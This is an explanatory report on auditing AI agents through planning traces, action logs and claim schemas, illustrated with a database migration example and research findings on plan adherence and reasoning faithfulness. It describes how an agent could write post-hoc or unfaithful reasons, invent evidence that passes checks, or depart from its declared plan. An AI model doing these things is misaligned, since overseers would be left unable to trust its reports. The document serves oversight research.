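# Auditing long AI reasoning through planning traces, declared assumptions and stated uncertainty

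## What an auditor of AI reasoning needs to know

Auditing AI reasoning means examining the records an AI system leaves in order to judge how it reached a result. The auditor may be a person or another program, but is separate from the system under review. Auditing matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks largely by themselves, using tools, over many steps. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents, sometimes in financial services or critical national infrastructure. It lists mistakes first among the things overseers may need to detect.

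*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating an incident afterwards. The paper uses "audit" only for the checks before deployment, but this report uses it for all three, because judging a piece of reasoning from its records is much the same work each time. How well an auditor can do that work depends on monitorability, the degree to which a given monitor can detect a given property of a system's behaviour from the evidence it sees. Evidence that is enough to detect a skipped step may be useless for detecting a bad inference.

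### How an agent works through a task

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It cannot copy a file or query a database unaided. To turn it into an agent, developers place it inside a second program that connects it to tools, and the two run in a loop:

1. The model receives the task, together with everything that has happened so far.
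2. It writes some reasoning about what to do next.
3. It writes a tool call, such as a command for a server.
4. The surrounding program runs the command and adds the output to the text.
5. The model reads the longer text and continues, until it writes a final message instead of another tool call.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The job has four steps: copy the data, verify that the copy matches the original, switch the company's website to the new server, and delete the original. This is a long-horizon task, meaning that its outcome depends on many linked steps and an early mistake can spoil later work. Each of the four steps may take dozens of commands. Their order also matters, because the company can use the original to repair a fault in the copy, but may have nothing to repair it from once the original is deleted.

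A run of this kind can leave three records. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text the model writes while working towards an answer or action. The planning trace records the system's goals, intended steps, alternatives, expected results and later changes of plan. Some agents write it as a separate document; for others, an auditor has to look for it in the reasoning trace, which may not contain it. The action log records the agent's tool calls and commands, with their outputs.

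The surrounding program normally writes the action log, and the model writes the other two. The log is therefore better evidence of what happened on the server, but it is a poor guide to why. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a second language model as the monitor, which may review the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

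These records may leave out some of what an auditor needs, such as the agent's assumptions. An assumption is a claim that the reasoning relies on but that the task did not supply and the agent did not establish. In the migration, the agent might copy the tables over two hours, assuming that no customer changes an address in that time. If one does, the new database will be out of date from the start, even though every command succeeded.

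### What "migration complete" tells an auditor

At the end of the run the agent sends a message: "migration complete". From this the auditor learns that the run ended and that the model's last output was a report of success. The message is some evidence of actual success if the company has checked earlier messages of this kind and found them mostly right. It leaves a good deal open:

- whether every table arrived, including records that customers added or changed during the copying
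- what the verification consisted of (a comparison of row counts would pass a copy in which every telephone number had lost its last digit)
- whether the website now reads from the new server or still from the old one
- whether the agent deleted the old copy, and if so whether it did so before or after verifying the new one
- whether any command failed, and what the agent did about it.

The auditor can easily find out where the website gets its data by inspecting the servers. It is harder to check whether the new database matches the old one, because the agent's last step was to delete the old one. Unless the company kept a backup, the records of the run are the main evidence about the quality of the result, as well as about the reasoning.

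### Four questions that are easy to confuse

An auditor who asks whether the agent "got it right" may mean any of four things, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Question | Property | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer right? | Correctness | The result with the facts: the new database with what the old one held |
| Is the reasoning sound? | Soundness | Each conclusion with the support the agent had for it, and each premise with the facts |
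| Is the trace faithful? | Faithfulness | The reasoning trace with the computation that produced the output |
| Did the agent do what it said? | Plan adherence | The planning trace with the action log |

Reasoning is sound when its premises are true and its steps support its conclusions as strongly as stated. A right answer does not show that the reasoning was sound. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method fails on almost any other fraction. Similarly, the agent might infer from equal row counts that the two databases are identical and happen to be right, but the same inference may fail on the next migration. Sound reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer when it shows only that the answer is probable. An agent that compares a large random sample of records and concludes that the copy is very probably intact has reasoned well,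 even if a damaged record lies outside the sample.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects the computation that produced the output. A trace that accurately shows the poor inference behind a decision is still faithful. A trace can also be well reasoned but unfaithful. For example, the agent's trace might contain a careful argument for deleting the old copy, when the deciding factor was a line in the instructions asking it to finish by five o'clock. Reading the trace more closely will not reveal this, because the trace may leave out what actually influenced the output, so researchers test for it by experimenting on the model.

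Plan adherence is easier to examine. It is the degree to which an agent's actions follow its declared plan, including any declared revisions. If the plan included a checksum (a short code computed from the data, which almost certainly changes if the data change) and the log contains only a row count, the agent departed from its plan. Deciding whether that was a fault requires judging soundness, because an agent can follow a foolish plan exactly or drop a planned step for a good reason it never wrote down.

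### Why length matters

If each step succeeds with probability p, and success at one step has no bearing on success at another, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is about 96% for four steps but about 37% for 100. So if the four steps of the migration amount to 100 commands, and any one error spoils the result, an agent that gets each command right 99% of the time will fail more often than it succeeds.

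*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) defines measures that separate the two levels. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which the model carries out one update correctly, whether or not it started from a correct state. Task accuracy is the share in which it completes a given number of steps without a mistake. Horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy drops below a chosen threshold, usually one half. Under the simple formula, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. A gain in step accuracy of less than one percentage point, which a short test might not detect, makes the horizon ten times longer.

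If one of 100 steps is faulty, an auditor who checks 20 of them at random will miss the fault four times in five.

Real steps, however, are seldom independent. An agent that reads an error message and tries again can recover, so the formula may underestimate the chance of success. Errors can also come in runs, as when an agent mixes up the two servers and gets every later command wrong as a result. Combining confidence across dependent steps is a separate problem, but the 37% is best taken as an illustration of scale.

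### What experiments on long tasks have found

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured how accuracy falls with length on tasks where one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The main test was a puzzle in which the model sees a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and must give a series of swaps between neighbours that turns the row into a target arrangement. A puzzle's depth, which ranged from 1 to 60, is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. A simple search program solves any of these puzzles in under a tenth of a second. The researchers applied the model's swaps and gave credit only if the final row matched the target exactly.

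The researchers tested twelve models from six organisations, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and several open-weight Llama and Qwen models, giving each model 5,000 puzzles in each condition. Without tools, GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Accuracy fell below 50% at a depth of between 19 and 31 steps, depending on the model. The researchers call this depth the deterministic horizon.

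A constant error rate does not fit this curve. At a steady 2% per step, GPT-4o would have solved about 55% of puzzles at depth 30. Guo and colleagues fitted a rate that starts near 2% and rises by about a tenth of a percentage point with each step, which gives roughly the 34% they observed. They chose those numbers to match the data, so the agreement supports the shape of the curve but does not independently confirm their proposed cause, which is that the model's internal access to its own earlier text weakens.

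The other conditions tested possible remedies. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the twelve models scored between 17% and 42% unaided. Telling them the correct number of swaps added 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points, and encouraging them to reason at greater length added about one point. Extra training on ideal solutions, tried only on a small Llama model, also added about one point. With access to an exact solver, the models scored between 76% and 94%. The remaining failures occurred when models misformatted a request to the solver or miscopied its result. An agent migrating a database uses tools in much the same way, so an auditor has reason to check closely where it copies a server's output into its reasoning.

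For anyone reading traces, the most useful measurement may be a less prominent one, the overlap between the arrangements a model claimed to have reached and those its own swaps really produced. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the figure was 0.83 at depth 5, 0.23 at depth 30 and 0.04 at depth 50, by which point the model's written reasoning described a row of items that its swaps had not produced.

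Guo and colleagues state in both their paper and their conference slides that long reasoning causes the failure. Their experiment gives only limited support for this, because deeper puzzles are also harder and the prompt for longer reasoning did no harm. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of inferring the best explanation from evidence, shows a similar decline in newer models. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy fell from 78.5% with two-step chains of reasoning to 53.1% with eight-step chains. *AbductionBench* describes the link between chain length and accuracy as an association, because longer chains also indicate harder cases. On long inputs, the same model scored 27.5% when it answered directly and 85.8% with three or four steps, so some written reasoning helped.

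*LongCoT* extends the question beyond puzzles with a single kind of move, using 2,500 expert-designed problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem has a short statement and a checkable answer, but solving it requires many interdependent steps that can take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Leading models can manage each step on its own, so *LongCoT* attributes failures to the length and structure of the reasoning. At release, GPT 5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.1%.

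Newer models have since replaced the ones that produced those scores, and the set-up around a model can matter as much as the model. *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)* recounts how Raymond Weitekamp, a day after the release, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13.0% to 45.4% on LongCoT-mini. This is a smaller version, and its scores are not comparable with those above. Weitekamp used a recursive language model. DSPy's *RLM* explains that this method keeps the material in a programming environment, where the model can write code and call other models to work on parts of it. The gain was uneven, with accuracy still only 6.3% in mathematics and 4% in computer science.

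Current agents also struggle with long professional tasks. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists Opus 5.5 as the leader on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of extended professional workflows with verifiable outcomes, with a pass rate of 38.2%. A pass rate does not show at which step the other attempts failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked for that information on another long-horizon test, on which the two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, by comparing each action with the accompanying reasoning in 160 replays.

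## What a planning trace records and how it is written

ARC Prize could make that comparison because the models had written some reasoning with each action. A planning trace can give an auditor similar material for a whole task if the agent records what it plans to do and why, and keeps the earlier entries when its plans or reasons change.

The idea is older than language models. Expert systems, which reached conclusions by applying rules supplied by specialists, could explain themselves by replaying the rules they had used. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, recount that this led Swartout and Moore to call for better explanations in 1993. Later systems for air combat and small military units recorded their decisions during missions and explained them on request, but they mainly reacted to events and did not make their own plans.

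Langley and colleagues used the term "explainable agency" for an ability they thought agents still lacked. An agent should be able to report which alternatives it considered while planning and what it expected of each. It should also relate its actions to its plans and explain where events departed from a plan and how it adapted, all in terms people understand. It needs to store its choices and reasons as it works so that it can give these explanations.

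A faithful account of reasoning is harder to get from a language model than from an expert system. An expert system reached its conclusions by applying its rules, so replaying those rules showed how it got there, but a language model's written plan isn't guaranteed to reflect the computation that produces its answer.

Some coding agents already keep plans as ordinary text files. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) describes such files for its Codex agent as "living documents", which let a user check the approach before a long run begins. With a very similar file, the agent worked for more than seven hours from a single prompt, though that does not show how long it would have worked without the file. A forum user's partial reconstruction of the template, *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, has sections for progress, surprises, decisions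 and outcomes, and requires enough detail that a novice could do the job from the file alone. Someone continuing the work mainly needs the latest version, but an auditor also needs the old ones because they show what the agent believed at the time.

### A plan record for the database migration

In the migration example, the record might look like this at 11:40, when the agent has copied the data and found a mismatch.

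Plan 1, written at 09:00, before the first command:

- Goal: the website runs on the new server with all customer data intact.
- Constraints: the website may be offline for at most ten minutes, and a manager must approve any deletion.
- Rejected alternative: close the website during the copying. Copying takes about two hours, which would break the ten-minute limit.

| Step | Precondition | Expected result | If the result differs | Log entries |
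|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the data | The new server has room for every table | All tables arrive without errors | Remove the partial copy and start again | 5–38 |
| 2. Verify the copy | Step 1 has finished | Checksums match for every table | Keep the website on the old server and revise the plan | 39–57 |
| 3. Switch the website | All checksums match | A test record appears on the new server | Point the website back to the old server | None yet |
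| 4. Delete the original | The website works on the new server and a manager has approved | The old server holds no customer data | Stop and report | None yet |

Plan 2, written at 11:40, replaces plan 1:

- Trigger: log entry 57, where the checksums for the customer table differ.
- Reason: customers probably changed records during the copying.
- Change: before step 3, pause the website, copy the changed records and repeat step 2.

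The goal and constraints restate the company's instructions in the agent's words, so the auditor can compare the two. A misreading here can make every later step wrong, even if the agent carries it out well. The rejected alternative shows that the agent considered a safer method, and the auditor can check the reason for rejecting it against the instructions and the actual copying time. Without that entry, the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had considered the risk of copying from a live database.

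Preconditions let a program check the order of the steps. If a deletion requires approval and the log shows no approval before it, the agent broke its own plan. The practice of listing what an action requires and what it changes goes back to STRIPS, an early planning program, as *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes in describing its own planning language.

An expected result is useful only if it is specific enough to fail. If the plan says only "verification succeeds", a row count could satisfy it, so "checksums match for every table" is a better expected result. The conditions for changing the plan must also be specific, because an agent that decides what a mismatch means only after finding one can more easily dismiss it as harmless.

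The links to the action log let the auditor go from a conclusion to the evidence for it. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) give an example from their work at Oracle, in which an agent investigates connection failures on a database cluster. The agent writes its intent, observation and inference beside each tool call. It plans to check name lookup, the listeners (programs that accept connections), the network and recent changes, in that order. At step 2, it finds no listener on the third machine. It then writes a second plan, naming step 2 as the trigger, and traces the fault to a memory shortage on that machine. Its verdict cites the steps that support it and the step that ruled out each rival explanation.

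One of those citations does not support the agent's claim. The agent rejects a network fault because, it says, step 1 showed that all the machines were reachable. But step 1 was a name lookup, which returns machines' addresses without contacting them, and the agent dropped its planned network check when it changed plans. The listener check in step 2 may be better evidence, but the agent did not cite it. The diagnosis could still be correct. A reader could not have found the gap in evidence from a summary that only listed "network fault" as ruled out.

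### Why the reason should come before the action

Two agents can run the same command for different reasons. In Vispute and Kadam's example, one agent might check the listeners because its plan covers every layer in turn, and another because the error message contained a telling code. Their action logs would be identical at that point. A program could search the model's other text for a reason afterwards, but that text may not contain one, or may contain one made up to fit the action.

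An agent that explains an action afterwards already knows the outcome and can choose a reason to fit it. Suppose it deletes the old database and then runs three checks, of which one succeeds. It can cite that check as its reason. If it had to give its reason before the deletion, it would have to name a check without knowing the result, which might prove it wrong. Recording the reason first also gives a person or a program the chance to stop the action. These benefits depend on the entries being in their true order, so the surrounding program, not the model, should record the times.

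*EPISTEME* (2026) describes a simple way to make a coding agent explain each command before running it. A coding agent usually has a shell tool, which runs whatever command the model passes to it. The design adds two required fields to each call, one for the type of act and one for a short reason. The surrounding program, called a harness, rejects any call in which either field is missing or malformed. The type is useful because the command alone can be ambiguous. For example, an agent might count rows as a first look at the database or as the final verification, and the auditor needs to ask whether a row count is enough only in the second case.

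A model can write its reason for an action before acting but after it has already decided. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, chose whether to call a tool. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the choice from the model's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. The probe scored above 90% for both models on both sets of test questions, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%.

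That result might only mean that the questions made the choice easy to predict. In a second experiment, the researchers altered the internal activity to push the models towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction, and the models often justified the new choice in their written reasoning. When a user asked for a song and the only available tool set the volume, one model normally explained that it could not play music. After the intervention, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

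Even a reason written early may justify a choice the model had effectively already made, at least in small models facing a yes-or-no choice. But later events can contradict that reason, so it is better evidence than an explanation written after the outcome is known.

### NormCode and the Minimal Explanation Packet

The migration plan above is separate from the commands, and the agent could ignore it. Guan and colleagues reduce that risk by making the plan the program. In NormCode, each step specifies an output, an operation and the inputs it uses, and a controlling program runs each step once its inputs are ready. Every step has a number, such as 1.3.2, that also appears in the logs. A compiler translates the formal plan into plain English so a specialist who cannot read the notation can review it before the run. The notation also separates the steps that call a language model from mechanical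 ones, such as selecting or combining data, so an auditor knows where to look first after a failure.

The most useful feature for judging reasoning is that each step receives only the inputs the plan passes to it. If the verification step receives only two lists of checksums, a five o'clock deadline elsewhere in the instructions cannot have directly influenced the comparison. An auditor could not rule out this influence in an ordinary agent, which rereads everything so far before each step.

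How the model uses its inputs within a step remains hidden. A bad plan compiles as readily as a good one because, as Guan and colleagues write, "compilation validates structure, not intent". In their first demonstration, NormCode ran its own compiler as a plan of about 50 steps. In the second, a plan of about 25 steps added numbers of up to 150 digits without error, but it did so by generating ordinary Python code, so its accuracy is weak evidence about a language model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues have not yet compared NormCode with simpler methods.

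Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, start from the other end of the run. Their Minimal Explanation Packet is a compact file that a program assembles once the agent has reached a decision. It contains:

- a summary of the plan, with its decision points and rejected alternatives
- the inputs, outputs and errors of each tool
- references to the evidence the agent retrieved
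- any safety rules the run triggered and any unequal treatment of groups
- signatures, timestamps and an estimate of the energy used.

Hashes, short codes computed from files like checksums, link the packet to the records made during the run. Before releasing the decision, a gate verifies the signatures and hashes, and checks that any disparity between groups is within a set limit and that the plan and the actions agree closely enough. If any check fails, the system alerts a person and rolls the decision back. Raza and colleagues propose the packet but leave testing to future work.

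A program assembles the packet at the end, so the packet's account of the agent's reasons is only as good as the records made earlier. The gate suits an agent that produces a recommendation, because a company can hold the recommendation back until the packet passes. In the migration, the agent would already have run its commands, including the deletion, by the time the gate checked the packet.

### TRACE and the rule of no change without a record

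*TRACE* (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence; Chang and Chang, 2026) puts a check before any lasting change. Its unit is a claim on which such a change depends. The schema, or fixed list of fields, has 33 fields for any claim and ten more for causal claims. The only field specifically for assumptions is one of those ten. Chang and Chang sort the most important fields into six groups, which the right-hand column below applies to the claim that the new server holds all the customer data.

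| Group | What the fields hold | Possible entry at 11:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | The claim, its kind and the form of reasoning it needs | A factual claim inferred from checksums |
| Anatomy | Premises, the warrant that links them to the claim, and defeaters that would overturn it | Warrant: matching checksums mean matching data. Defeater: a customer changed a record during the copying |
| Evidence and settlement | The evidence, the credibility of its sources, and objections with their outcome | Log entry 57, which shows a mismatch |
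| Causal | What sort of causal claim it is, and whether the evidence can settle it | Not needed |
| Outcome | The verdict, failed tests, missing evidence and a suggested repair | Defer. Copy the changed records and compare again |
| Infrastructure | Versions, authorship, revisions and what other programs did with the record | First version. The migration program held the deletion |

The verdict can be to accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject the claim. A program submits the finished record to a checking service, which rejects a malformed record and lists its faults. The service adds a valid record to an append-only store, where nobody edits existing entries. Corrections are added as new versions linked to the old ones. How well such a store withstands deliberate tampering is a separate problem.

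The fields constrain what an agent does because every durable change of state requires a record that carries a verdict. Chang and Chang compare this rule to a write-ahead log, in which a database records each change before making it. Under the rule, the migration agent could read tables and compute checksums freely, but it could not delete the original until a record about the copy existed.

Programs that act on the records must declare which versions of the schema they can read and refuse all others. If a record is incomplete or unreadable, they must withhold the action. They must also apply their own policy on what a verdict permits, because a well-supported claim does not by itself give permission to act on it. For example, a program that deletes databases might require human approval even after an "accept". Finally, they must add their decision to the record.

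Chang and Chang illustrate all this with an imaginary flood rescue. Four residents are waiting for a boat. The planning software offers three options: send the boat through the short North Channel, send a drone to inspect that channel, or send the boat by the longer South Detour, which is known to be open. A prediction model gives the northern trip a success value of 0.92. It also reports a support score of only 0.28 and an out-of-distribution score of 0.82, which mean that the forecast lies outside the conditions the model can handle reliably. The records then build up as follows:

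1. The claim that the North Channel is passable fails the support test. The verdict is "defer", with a current view of the channel as the missing evidence and a drone flight as the repair. The mission controller holds the boat.
2. A second record covers the drone flight, which commits the mission to little. The controller clears the flight and nothing else.
3. The drone finds debris in the channel. A new version of the first record rejects the northern route, and the original forecast stays in the store.
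4. A further record supports the South Detour. A human commander approves, and the controller sends the boat, citing the exact version that authorised the trip.

Chang and Chang chose the numbers in the example to illustrate how the fields work. They report no performance test, but they propose one in which two identical agents work through the same tasks for several weeks and only one has to pass the gate before writing to its memory. If that agent does no better than the other, they accept that the schema is only an archive.

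### When the model fills in its own audit form

The flood example works because the prediction model's scores correctly showed that its prediction was unreliable. With a false support score of 0.95 and an equally false out-of-distribution score, the same gate could have sent the boat into the debris. A general objection to TRACE is that a language model may write most of a record, including the evidence and the verdict, so the system under review writes much of its own audit. This objection is especially awkward for Chang and Chang, who argue that language models work by association and have no built-in machinery for testing an argument.

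They reply that the schema turns an unreliable generator into a "checkable proposer". The model only suggests entries, each in a field that other checks can test, and no entry takes lasting effect until it passes those checks. They do not assume that the model fills in the fields reliably, and they want developers to measure this against human judgement. They say in advance that poor agreement on how to classify claims would count against the whole design.

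This answers part of the objection, because a program can detect an empty field or a verdict that contradicts the scores beside it. But entries can be consistent with each other and still be false, and Chang and Chang concede that a writer who invents evidence can pass every gate. They also propose removing the decisive evidence and checking whether the verdict changes. This would reveal a verdict that didn't depend on that evidence, but it wouldn't detect invented evidence.

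Catching invented evidence requires facts from a source other than the model. The harness in *EPISTEME* compares the agent's workspace before and after each command. If the result conflicts with what the agent declared, the harness logs the conflict next to the declaration. For example, if the agent declares that a command will only inspect the workspace and a file disappears, the journal records both the declaration and the deletion. This comparison could still miss a deletion on a remote database server.

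Vispute and Kadam record more widely, with one recorder between the agent and its tools, another on shell commands and a third on file changes. The agent can read these logs but not alter them. After the run, a program compares them with the agent's own record and calculates a score between 0 and 1. It looks for actions the agent left out or made up, and for inputs that differ, as when an agent reports searching the Montreal region but its request named Ashburn. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the score covers only what the agent did. The intent, observation and inference remain the agent's own account, and tests of the method across varied workloads are still under way.

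*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar check before the action. A server compares the claims in the agent's explanation with facts it holds itself, such as the current policy and a trusted description of the tool. The model's claim cannot replace a missing fact. A risky action may need confirmation even when the explanation is consistent. The prototype relies on other components to protect the audit records from alteration and to establish the state of the system at the moment of execution. Before the agent deletes the old database, the company most needs to know that state, especially whether the copy matches the original.

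## Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

An agent can pass a check on every action and still depart from its plan. An auditor can measure plan adherence by comparing the planning trace with the action log, without looking inside the model. This comparison doesn't measure whether the plan was good, so Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) score plan quality separately in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*

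Scoring adherence to a plan also requires a record of the plan. Jia and colleagues tested their method on three sets of agent runs but had to leave out adherence for two of them because the records did not include the agents' plans.

### How to score adherence

1. Split the plan into units that would each leave a mark in the log. "Copy the data" is one, but "work carefully" is not.
2. Match each unit to the actions that carried it out, and note any unit without a match.
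3. Judge each action against the plan in force at the time. In the migration, the plan written at 11:40 added a pause in the website's service. Before then, pausing the website would have departed from the plan. Afterwards, failing to pause it would.

The hard part of checking whether an agent followed its plan is matching its actions to the planned steps. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent planned to carry one pillow to the sofa and then find and fetch a second. It found both on an armchair, took the first and immediately tried to take the second. Then it delivered the first pillow and went back for the other. A program that matched "take the second pillow" to the earliest action of that kind would report that the agent had broken its own order. The paper's verifier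 instead looks for a set of matches that preserves the declared order, ignoring extra actions in between. It counts a plan as kept only if every part of the plan it can score has a match.

People often disagree about whether an agent kept to its plan. Two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs and gave the same answer on 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. It therefore did about as well as a second person, but neither the verifier nor a person is reliable enough to settle a dispute about one run.

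A language model can also do the scoring. Oota and colleagues instruct theirs to score against the new plan after an explicit revision, and not to assume that a step happened just because the task succeeded. Jia and colleagues use several language-model judges, each with its own instructions and one narrow question, such as whether the agent followed its plan or called its tools correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 served as every judge in most of their experiments. Together, the judges found 95% of the 281 errors that people had marked in one set of runs, while a single general judge found at most 55%. Those figures cover errors of every kind, so they don't measure how well the judges detect departures from a plan.

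Judging an agent against its latest plan can also be misleading, because an agent that keeps rewriting its plan can always be following it. In one set-up that Oota and colleagues tested, the agent could revise its remaining steps after completing each one. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it completed every planned unit on ALFWorld but still failed 37% of the tasks. An auditor should therefore check what prompted each revision, as well as the score for following the plan.

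### When developers supply the plan

Many coding agents receive their plan from the developer. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents follow such plans, using 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs. Its standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, mainly on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports.

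They calculate compliance from three fractions:

- **Coverage** is the share of planned phases that appear in the run at all.
- **Order** is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined, so unplanned kinds of work lower it.

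The overall score is the geometric mean of coverage, order and fidelity. In one run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before navigating to the code. It covered all four phases and added none, but only three first appeared in sequence, so it scored (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.91. Another agent went from navigation to patching and then stopped. Its coverage and order were both 0.5 and its fidelity was 1, so it scored 0.63.

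For the migration, the same formula gives a risky deviation and a harmless one nearly the same score. An agent that deletes the original database before verifying the copy, but otherwise follows the four steps, scores 0.91. An agent that does everything in order and then adds a written summary scores 0.93. Only the first agent has put the company's data at risk, so an auditor needs to know which step went wrong.

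The classification of actions behind these scores is at least reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by phase, and they agreed with each other and with the program at a kappa of 0.99. But recognising a single action as a code edit is much easier than judging whether a whole run followed a plan.

Liu and colleagues then changed the plan and compared the results with those under the standard one.

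| Change to the plan | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | All four models solved fewer, with only small drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| No reproduction phase | All four solved fewer |
| No validation phase | A large drop for GPT-5 mini and a slight one for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Small drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, larger ones for both DeepSeek models |
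| Summary of changes at the end | Little effect, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | Moderate drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, almost no change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | All four solved more |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. One reason may be that a model is less likely to do a useful phase of work if the plan omits it. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only the reproduction phase. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is weaker. It wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 problems when the reproduction phase was missing, but also on 413 when given the harmless request for a summary. Its failures may reflect its sensitivity to changes in its instructions more than the quality of the plans.

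The reminders were meant to help in long runs, where the plan sits at the top of a growing text and may lose its influence. They raised the success of all four models but clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues suggest that reminders stop agents from wandering into irrelevant parts of the code, a benefit that could easily fail to show up in a compliance score based on four broad phases.

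Compliance was significantly higher in successful runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy problems, where the bug report already gave enough detail to locate the fault, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Its compliance was, if anything, slightly lower when it succeeded. Liu and colleagues therefore advise developers to use compliance as a warning signal and not to train agents to maximise it.

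### When agents write their own plans

Oota and colleagues studied plans that agents declared themselves. They tested Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and the web-task collections Mind2Web and WebArena. In the main test, the model wrote a plan and then worked in the usual loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. The plan stayed in the model's text, but nothing forced the model to follow it.

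On WebArena, between 42% and 68% of runs kept the declared structure, depending on the model. On the other three benchmarks the range was 12% to 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 22% to 45%, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench.)

Agents were much less likely to follow longer plans. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more. Some decline is inevitable because one missed step counts as failure. But if Gemma had followed each step at the constant rate implied by its shorter plans, it would have followed about 36% of the six- and seven-step plans, but it followed only 5%. Longer plans probably also come from harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause.

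Writing a plan had little effect on whether the agent succeeded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 44% of ALFWorld tasks without a plan and 48% with one, while on SWE-bench its success rate fell from 38% to 36% with a plan. The quality of a plan, as another language model judged it, was also only weakly related to success, with a correlation never stronger than 0.18 on ALFWorld.

Success rose much more when a program enforced the plan. Oota and colleagues built four such programs. One breaks the task into subgoals and gives them to the model one at a time. Another, called Search, has the model write as many as four alternative plans and runs each from a fresh start, then a judge chooses the best run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 92% of ALFWorld tasks with Search and 44% of SWE-bench problems with the subgoal program.

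Search benefits from several attempts, but three ordinary runs with the same judge reached only 53% on ALFWorld. The 92% and 44% also come from the best of the four programs, which the researchers could identify only afterwards. When the model chose the program for each task, it scored 72% and 42%, which still beat an unenforced plan. The experiment supports building plans into the software that runs the agent, but it can't show how much of the gain came from following the plan, because the programs also change how often the model replans and what it sees at each step.

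### Whether a written plan reflects planning

If agents so often depart from their plans, the plans may not describe how they choose their actions. Researchers have looked for planning in the model's internal activity, the text of its reasoning and the way it picks each step.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes at each token. The probes were trained to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens, or the total length of the reasoning from the hidden states at one point in the reasoning. If the model had worked out precise steps in advance, a probe should have detected them early. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, which they had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the study's 12 kinds of task.

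In one task, the models counted through a sequence to determine whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times. With one digit left to count, the probe for the smaller model gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, this rose to 0.97. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern. On general knowledge questions, the probes detected some information about the answer from the start, but their predictions were less accurate than the model's own answers without reasoning. Predictions of later tokens became less accurate with distance, and predictions of total length were mostly unreliable.

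Xu and colleagues conclude that models mostly work out their next few steps without a precise overall plan. This fits the earlier finding that a probe could predict a model's choice to use a tool before it wrote any reasoning, because a simple yes-or-no choice may not need intermediate steps. However, a model could have a plan without yet knowing the answer, like a person who decides to count digits one by one. The probes could also have missed information that the model held in a form they couldn't read.

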